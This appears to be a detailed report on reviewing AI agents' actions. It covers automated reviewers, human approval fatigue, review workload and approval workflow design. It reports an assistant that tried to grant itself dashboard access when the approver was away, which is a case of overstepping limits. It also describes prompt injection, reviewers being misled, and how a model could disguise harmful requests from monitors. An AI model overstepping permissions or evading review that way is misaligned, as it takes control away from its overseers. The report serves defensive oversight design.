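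A further experiment shows that the difference came from the report, not from a stricter model. A reviewer that read the full conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. When the model instead had to predict a command's effects, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

Approval with Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second. The harder problem is that Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it switches off the network. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a program might behave differently when it runs again, and that neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

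A company could use the same idea for the sales agent. The access gateway could run the query, hold back the result and tell the reviewer that it contains 12,000 rows. This wouldn't work for an email, because nobody can test the effect of sending one without sending it.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands, but has no network access. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, it asks for permission, and Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent, which approves or refuses the action and gives a reason. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review.

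*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it has an incentive to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether the action should run.

Their snapshot of use inside OpenAI follows 10,000 actions:

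- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the seven refusals, Codex continued in a safer way. In the other three cases it stopped and asked the user.

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and the proportions depend heavily on the sandbox. A company whose agents constantly need network access would send many more requests to the reviewer.

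The snapshot shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people but not how often it is right. In a sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. If every user had been right, the false positive rate would be about 0.9%. But some users approve requests without reading them, so a few of the refusals in the sample may have been correct.

OpenAI used artificial cases to measure how often Auto-review approved dangerous actions, because its real traffic contained too few of them. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection in three selected categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data.

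When OpenAI added the other categories, such as deleting or altering data, the 99.3% fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. This may well be true, but it means the higher figure leaves out the attacks people are most likely to disagree about.

OpenAI's Auto-review had 90% recall on overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode had 83%, but this doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because the test cases were different. Anthropic used real actions that somebody had objected to, while OpenAI generated its cases. Artificial cases are often more obvious, as Anthropic's own results suggest. Both stages of auto mode together caught 94% of its artificial exfiltration attempts.

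### What each system reads and leaves unchecked

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation from May 2026, the reviewing agent can read relevant tool results and the messages that Codex shows the user. These inputs are the main difference from auto mode.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions except reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary and other actions that need approval |
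| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, most tool calls, written project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results |
| What the reviewer doesn't read | Agent's messages and most tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| What runs without review | Read-only tools, most project edits and commands allowed by narrow rules | Anything the sandbox and the company's rules allow |

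If the sales agent ran in Claude Code, the classifier would normally review both its database query and its visit to the outside website. The classifier could block the query because the account manager asked about only one customer.

In Codex, the result would depend on how the company had set up the database tool. If the tool didn't require approval, the query would run without review. The visit to a new website would then trigger a review, and the reviewing agent might notice from the tool results that Codex had just fetched 12,000 customer records. Auto mode's classifier would lack this useful evidence unless the company had added a note. But Codex's reviewing agent might also read an instruction planted in a support ticket, a risk Anthropic avoids by removing tool results.

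Auto-review's sandbox doesn't prevent damage to files that Codex is allowed to edit. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their benchmarks happens inside the workspace, where requests would never have reached the reviewer.

A company can use both a sandbox and a reviewer that checks most commands. Claude Code, for example, has a sandbox for shell commands that works alongside auto mode. If too many routine actions in Codex need review, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox first, using narrow permissions rather than a broad rule like the Python one described earlier.

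### Current defaults and the companies' cautions

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for individual and team plans. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode for all users, including those on enterprise plans or with access through cloud providers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, gives the same default.

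Manual mode is still the default for automated runs without a user and for sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Administrators can choose a different default or switch auto mode off. A company that has done neither should check which version its developers run, because an update may already have replaced their approval prompts.

In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans. The published tests mainly cover coding, so they are a poor guide to how well the classifier will judge a request about customer records or contracts.

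Codex uses Auto-review only if the user or company selects it as the reviewer in Codex's settings. A company can write its own review policy, which takes precedence over an individual user's. The company can replace the section of the default policy that describes the company's circumstances, and OpenAI keeps the rest.

Neither company calls its reviewer a guarantee. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes small trials from August in which an outside researcher, Rehberger, misled auto mode. OpenAI also says Auto-review isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its intentions, because it could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

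Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business depends on. For other work, it argues that an automated reviewer should be compared with what users would otherwise do. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. For those users, a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement. It could be worse for someone who reads every request carefully, although Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that few people do.

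## What human reviewers catch and how many requests they can handle

Automated reviewers still leave some decisions to people. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A company might also want its security team to look at every request that an automated reviewer flags. Whether this makes the company safer depends on how many requests people have to read and how many of the harmful ones they notice.

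### How many alerts reach a person

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and an automated reviewer sends any that look suspicious to a person. The volumes are invented, but the reviewer has the 83% recall and 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode in March.

- It flags 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 harmful requests.
- It flags 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400 harmless requests.
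- That makes about 408 alerts a day, and 8.3 / 408 ≈ 2% of them are harmful.

At two minutes per alert, the reviewing would take nearly 14 hours a day and turn up one real problem in every 49 alerts.

These steps use the precision formula from the first section. The total number of requests cancels out of it, so the agents' activity level affects the review workload but not precision. A company that doubles its agents' activity still gets 2% precision but needs 27 hours of review a day.

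By the same formula, lowering the false positive rate would improve precision more than raising recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%, because so few requests are harmful. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly a fiftieth of what Anthropic measured. Uber's analysts had a better ratio of real to false alerts, but leaked credentials were fairly common there.

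### How long a request waits

The daily total understates the problem because requests arrive unevenly. If several come at once, the agents that made them have to wait, and so do the people who gave those agents their tasks.

A standard queueing model gives a rough idea of the delay. It assumes that requests arrive at random, at an average of λ per hour, and that one reviewer handles an average of μ per hour, with review times that also vary at random (technically, Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times). The average wait before a review starts is

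wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

A reviewer who needs two minutes on average can handle 30 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

Going from 20 to 27 requests an hour increases the work by about a third but more than quadruples the wait. Reviewers with no idle time can't catch up after a busy spell, so if a company keeps its reviewers fully occupied, its agents will be slowed down by waiting for reviews.

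If the 408 alerts in the example all arrived during an eight-hour working day, reviewers would receive 51 an hour. One reviewer would fall further behind all day, but two sharing a queue could keep the average wait to about five minutes. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a human review centre similarly, with several experts and a single queue, and includes a cost to the company for each escalated task and for the delay. The estimates here assume that requests arrive at random. Real waits would probably be longer, because forty account managers who all start work at nine o'clock would produce many requests at around the same time.

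Some companies let the action run and review it afterwards, which can prevent harm only if the review happens while the company can still undo the action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, requires every rule that calls in a person to state how long the company has to undo the action. If the queue is too long to meet that limit, the software refuses the request. *SARC* argues that escalation without a limit is "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight. Nobody can recall customer data from an outside website, so the sales agent would have to wait for a review before visiting one.

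### When to ask a person

Reviewing everything is expensive, so a company needs a rule for which requests justify a person's time. Such a rule can compare the expected loss with and without a review. Let

- p be the chance that the request is harmful,
- L the loss if a harmful request goes through,
- q the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful request, and
- c the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − q)L, plus the cost c. The review is therefore worthwhile when

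pqL > c

Suppose a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, so a two-minute review costs $2, and a harmful request costs the company $10,000.

| Request and reviewer | p | q | Expected saving (pqL) | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any request, careful reviewer | 0.01% | 80% | $0.80 | No |
| Flagged request, careful reviewer | 2% | 80% | $160 | Yes |
| Flagged request, inattentive reviewer | 2% | 10% | $20 | Yes |

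Asking about only the flagged requests saves money even with an inattentive reviewer who lets through nine out of ten harmful requests, whereas asking about every request would lose money even with a careful one. The rule only compares asking with letting the request run. Refusing outright may be better than either for actions with a very large L, such as deleting a production database.

Besides costing the reviewer's salary, each review delays the request and interrupts the reviewer's other work. Reviewers also refuse some harmless requests by mistake. *Queue & AI* (2026) models one of these effects, the extra delay that a long review causes for everyone else in the queue. In its model, the best policy is to spend no time on tasks below a certain risk and more time on riskier ones, with the threshold set by how scarce the reviewer's time is.

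The rule treats q as fixed, but a tired reviewer probably catches less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), by an independent researcher, shows how much this could matter by simulating the review of 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then its chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

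Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the fatigue he built into the model, so it isn't evidence of how quickly real people tire. It does show that a company needs to know how its reviewers respond to volume before it can choose how many requests to send them.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic made the largest published attempt to measure q for agents' permission prompts. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands.

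The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a person behind auto mode would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. They probably caught fewer because some commands were hard for both to recognise.

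Giving a person the final say over each command that auto mode blocks would have been much worse. The testers approved 800 of those 937 commands, so only 137 would have stayed blocked. People would presumably look more carefully if they knew a reviewer had objected, but the study didn't test this. Still, the figures are a good reason to make overriding a block harder than approving an ordinary prompt.

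People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. In the earlier illustration, the expected saving from asking about a flagged request would fall from $34 to $10. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly, in which case fatigue would not explain all of the decline.

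### How far the result applies to other companies

With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human result is roughly 12% to 16%, so chance is a minor concern. It is harder to know whether these testers behaved like a company's own staff.

Anthropic studied its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so a wrong decision would have had no consequences for them. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command there couldn't do real damage. A developer who might lose a week of her own work has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while real overeager actions tend to be less obvious.

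Each tester also saw only one altered prompt, so the study can't show whether a few people are reliably good at catching dangerous commands, or whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused during the study, so the comparison covers missed dangerous commands but not wrongly refused harmless ones.

These objections make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular company, but they probably don't explain the whole difference between 13.6% and 89%. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

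### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic also found that real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which it sees as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

The rejection rate for plans is a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work, so the same people are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when they have something meaningful to read. But they often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because the plan is dangerous, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure lost attention either.

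Reviewers have to check an agent's actions even if they have read its plan carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The sales agent's plan might include the reasonable-sounding step "compare with similar customers" without mentioning that this involves 12,000 rows.

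People's efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence that they find them burdensome. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among Codex users at OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of whom allowed every command that begins with "python".

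Missing or uninformative prompts can do more damage than inattentive clicking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Closer attention alone would not have prevented these cases.

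### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged and whose account owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

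Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other level of severity.

These percentages depend on which sessions the safety software flagged. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode involve serious unrequested harm, and the software flags all 63. If it also flags enough harmless sessions to bring the total to 1,000 with manual approval and 2,625 with auto mode, the results are 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes are equally safe. This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and so contain more actions that look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

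Users also choose their mode. Someone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand will have serious accidents more often in manual mode because more of the work there is risky. Manual-mode sessions may also include commands that a broad rule allowed without a prompt, and the outcomes of those commands don't measure reviewers' judgment. The comparison is useful because it covers real work, which the tester study doesn't, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the lower rate.

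### People do better when they understand the request

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the actions that the task required and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands blocked in Anthropic's study.

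Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, unlike an employee who sees one harmful request in a month.

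Approval rates varied widely between actions. Among participants who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, about 35% let it read the user's bank transactions, and only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since users are free to accept help they didn't ask for. In a company, however, the account manager can't consent for everyone affected. If she finds a comparison of all customers' prices useful, she might approve the sales agent's query without the authority to do so.

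Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later, and they then approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about. The group that reviewed every action individually approved 40%. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. In 24 of 56 cases, participants approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. It isn't clear why, but writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already made the important decision.

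Fewer prompts didn't obviously help either. In a third group, a model handled eight harmless actions by itself and asked about the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach actions, slightly less than the group with 18 prompts. Fatigue may only matter after many more prompts, but this result suggests that a shorter queue doesn't always improve decisions.

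### Habit, trust and confidence

The problem is much older than AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which an operator gets less practice as a system does more of the work, and so is least prepared when the system fails. The paper also reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Unlike approval fatigue, which builds up over many prompts, automation bias can affect a reviewer on the first one.

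Repetition also changes how people review agents' finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their individual reviewing periods and 36.8% in the second half. When all the reviews were ranked by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the lowest tenth to 42.4% in the highest, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

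The agents may have improved, since all four main ones received updates during the seven months. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. They consider habit more likely because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is some evidence for habit, but better code would also need fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had probably not become more lenient about everything.

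Experience and concern don't seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. It was highest, at 70%, among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who knew of none. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues took into account how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many prompts they approved.

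Access to the internet, outside services or connected tools was the action developers most often approved without close review (36%). The sales agent could use that access to send the customer table out of the company. The survey relies on self-reports, and its participants came mainly from LinkedIn and a paid research panel, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Reviewers also can't reliably tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. When the fault also made an automatic check fail, participants readily noticed it. When the check passed, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

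Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the fault, but careful checking is clearly slow. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. The two minutes per alert assumed in the calculations above would be more than enough for a simple permission prompt but far too short for a complicated code change. Allowing a realistic amount of time for such changes could multiply the 14 hours of daily review several times.

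A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came immediately after a failed check, and 1 of 11 when a task without a fault came in between. These groups are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap in results remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that.

### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require some companies to provide human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act calls for overseers who can watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene or override it when necessary.

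The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Commission proposed postponing Article 14, among other requirements (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*), and the change became law in July 2026. For systems that count as high-risk because of their use, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). These uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control (Holistic AI, *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*). For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

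Article 14 therefore probably covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that writes renewal summaries. A company using the applicant-ranking agent could hardly claim effective oversight if its recruiters approved nearly everything within seconds. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind describe what overseers must do but rarely consider whether people can do it at every decision. Companies with high-risk systems have until the end of 2027 to find out whether their reviewers can, and the studies above suggest that they won't learn this by asking reviewers how confident they feel.

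## How a fast approval workflow works, step by step

Suppose the company decides that a person must approve the sales agent's request for the whole customer table. A complete approval has six steps.

1. The access gateway holds the query, so nothing reaches the database yet.
2. Software chooses an approver who has authority over the data.
3. The approver sees what the agent wants to do and what could follow from it.
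4. The approver allows, narrows or refuses the request, in a way the agent can't imitate.
5. The gateway runs exactly what the approver allowed, once.
6. A log that the agent can't edit records the request, the decision and the result.

Software can hold, run and log a query in a fraction of a second, so the speed of the workflow depends on how soon the right person sees the request and how quickly they understand it.

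### Choosing the approver

The account manager knows whether she wanted a comparison with other customers, but she may not have the authority to give an agent every customer's prices. The owner of the customer database has that authority but doesn't know what she asked for. It makes sense to ask the account manager first, because if she didn't want the comparison, the owner never has to review the request.

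Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, recommends a similar division in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. In his hypothetical example, an employee asks an AI assistant for access to a dashboard and confirms the request before the assistant submits it. A designated approver then decides whether to grant access. The assistant can file the request, but only a separate service can change permissions. When Vuppala's team tested such an assistant, a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

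### What the approver should see

For the sales agent's query, the database owner's screen could look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Requester and instruction | The account manager: "Write a renewal summary for this customer" |
| Agent | The sales agent |
| Exact action and resource | Read all 12,000 rows of the customer table, including contacts and prices |
| Reason for the flag | The task is about one customer, and the agent usually reads 20 to 60 rows |
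| Destination of the data | The agent's session, which can open outside websites |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the data once it leaves the company |
| Narrower alternative | Prices for 20 similar customers, without names or contacts |

The company's software should fill in this screen from its own records. The agent's token identifies the requester and the agent, the gateway has the query, and the baseline gives the usual volume. An agent's own summary might leave out the number of rows or repeat a false reason from a planted instruction, so the screen should label any explanation that comes from the agent.

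Many products show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent was running. Most of these prompts showed only the raw command, and some asked only whether to allow the action.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more detailed approval screen leads to better decisions. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by finding out where the file's contents came from.

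Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
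| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was trying to send it to the auditor. The screen didn't label this a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the action with the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. It reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The volunteers also expected unsafe requests more than an employee would, since half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe.

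The fuller screens also made people refuse more harmless requests. If only 2% of flagged requests are harmful, as in the earlier calculation, replacing the shortest screen with the fullest would cause about nine more mistaken refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. Those extra refusals are worth accepting to protect a customer list, but probably not to protect a temporary file.

### When the screen itself is wrong

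To state the consequence of an action, software needs a record of where the data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every source the agent used when it created a file. The file inherits the restrictions on all those sources, even if it contains material from only one. Before a risky action, the monitor compares the file's origins with the user's limits and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or impossible to judge because evidence is missing.

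In scripted tests with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and couldn't judge six. For violations that depended on earlier steps, recall fell from 86% to 64% when some events were missing from the logs. An approver who trusts the screen would probably approve a request if the monitor had missed the problem, so the screen should show gaps in the evidence and let the approver open the log entries behind each statement.

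The monitor also prevented harm without human review. With one small, older model as the agent, 52 of 120 runs with planted instructions ended in an unauthorised effect. That number fell to six when software blocked everything the monitor flagged or couldn't judge, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. A company could block clear violations this way and send only the uncertain cases to a person.

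### An approval for one exact action

Suppose the database owner chooses the narrower alternative. The gateway could store the following record, with invented details.

```
requester:  account manager 17
agent:      sales-agent
action:     read prices
customers:  20 listed customer numbers
expires:    10:25
uses left:  1
```

The gateway compares the agent's next query with this record. If the agent adds contacts or a twenty-first customer, it needs a new approval. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a small query and run a large one. The gateway makes the same comparison when the approver changes the query, so the record has to contain the edited version. For example, LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject an action, according to Wang and colleagues.

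The same wording can have different effects at different times. A query for "all customers due for renewal" could return more rows tomorrow, and a command that runs a script could do something different if somebody edits the script. The record can therefore list the customers individually and store a fingerprint of the script, a short code that changes whenever the script does.

An approval should expire because the reasons for it may stop applying. In the design Vuppala describes in Biometric Update, the service that changes permissions reads the approved details from the workflow's own record. It then checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has moved to a different customer account since making the request, the workflow pauses for review.

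A single-use approval can cause a problem when a connection fails. Suppose an agent sends an approved payment and the bank receives it, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. If the agent tries again and the bank treats this as a new payment, the supplier gets paid twice.

The usual solution is to give each approved action an identifier and store the result under it. When the same agent repeats the same request, the system returns the stored result instead of running the action again. Vuppala suggests testing this before release by simulating a timeout after the system has saved a request, then checking that a retry returns the original tracking number and that only one request exists.

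### Confirmation the agent cannot produce

An agent that operates the account manager's browser may be able to click the approve button itself. For routine requests, Vuppala accepts a click in a signed-in session, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't supply, such as a passkey. A passkey is a secret key on a person's phone or computer that signs a confirmation only after the person unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. The signed confirmation is good evidence that the person was present, but they could still have approved the request without reading it.

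Company logins provide some evidence of how often people approve requests carelessly. When an attacker logs in with a stolen password, the system may ask the password's real owner to approve the login. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), by Microsoft's then director of identity security, reports that about 1% of users accept a simple request of this kind on the first try. An attacker who had the passwords of 1,000 employees and tried each one once would get into about ten accounts.

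Number matching makes this harder. Microsoft's documentation describes a login screen that displays a number, which the user has to type into an app on their phone. In an attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the account's real owner can't see it. Weinert says that number matching, together with details of the login's location and the app involved, eliminated these attacks in studies with Microsoft's customers. He gives no sample size, and Microsoft makes the phone app. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, calls it one of the best interim measures but says it is weaker than login methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys.

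Number matching would help less with agents. It stops people from approving a stranger's login because they can't see the number on the stranger's screen. The sales agent works for the account manager, so the number would appear on her screen whether the query was sensible or not.

### Sending the request to the approver's phone

The database owner probably isn't watching the sales agent work, so the request has to reach him elsewhere. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard way to do this, usually shortened to CIBA. It was written for cases such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity and doesn't mention AI agents. In *The role of AI in IAM*, Okta, which sells login software, recommends CIBA for agents' high-risk actions. For the sales agent, it would work like this.

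1. The gateway tells the company's login service whom to ask and which permission the agent needs.
2. The login service immediately returns a request number and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example.
3. The login service contacts the owner's phone, confirms his identity and asks for his decision. The agent has no access to the table in the meantime.
4. The gateway asks for the result every few seconds or waits for a notification.
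5. If the owner approves, the gateway exchanges the request number for a token. The number works only once. If he refuses or doesn't answer in time, the gateway receives a different error for each case.

CIBA by itself doesn't limit an approval to one query. The request number works only once, but the token remains valid until it expires. In the standard's example, the token also comes with a refresh token, which a program can use to get more tokens later. The company should leave out the refresh token and have the gateway limit each approval to one query.

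CIBA's optional message to the phone is also too short for the approval screen described above. It normally holds a brief code for matching the request on the phone to the one on another screen, so the phone needs to load the full details from the gateway. The company could also attach a structured description like those of Lodderstedt and colleagues, since CIBA allows extra fields.

Tapping "approve" takes a few seconds if the person expects the request. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed logins at the University of California, Irvine, where users confirm a password login with a tap in the Duo app. Across 16,851 approvals, the median time was 6.9 seconds, and three quarters took less than 10.5 seconds. But 4.35% of logins failed because the user didn't complete the Duo step.

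Nearly all of these users were students who had just typed their password, so they knew the request was coming. A database owner in a meeting would take longer to notice and read one. No company appears to have published comparable response times or error rates for agents' requests.

Many tasks may be able to tolerate a one-minute wait for approval. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 66% of agents in real use were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, though that time covers the whole response, not just the wait for approval. The sales agent could also write the rest of the renewal summary while it waits.

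### Approving each action, a plan or a session

A company can reduce the number of waits by having people approve more at once.

| What people approve | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | A wait at every sensitive step | People stop reading, or miss how the steps add up |
| A plan | One wait before the work starts | The agent's actions differ from the plan |
| A whole session | At most one wait | The permission covers requests nobody had in mind |
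| Each action, by two people | A wait for the slower person | More refusals of harmless requests, and each approver may rely on the other |

Among the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the most common approach is to have users approve individual commands or tool calls. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. GitHub's Copilot CLI, which works in a terminal, lets users grant permissions for an entire session. Many products also offer an "always allow" button. Each click expands the agent's permissions, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to reduce them.

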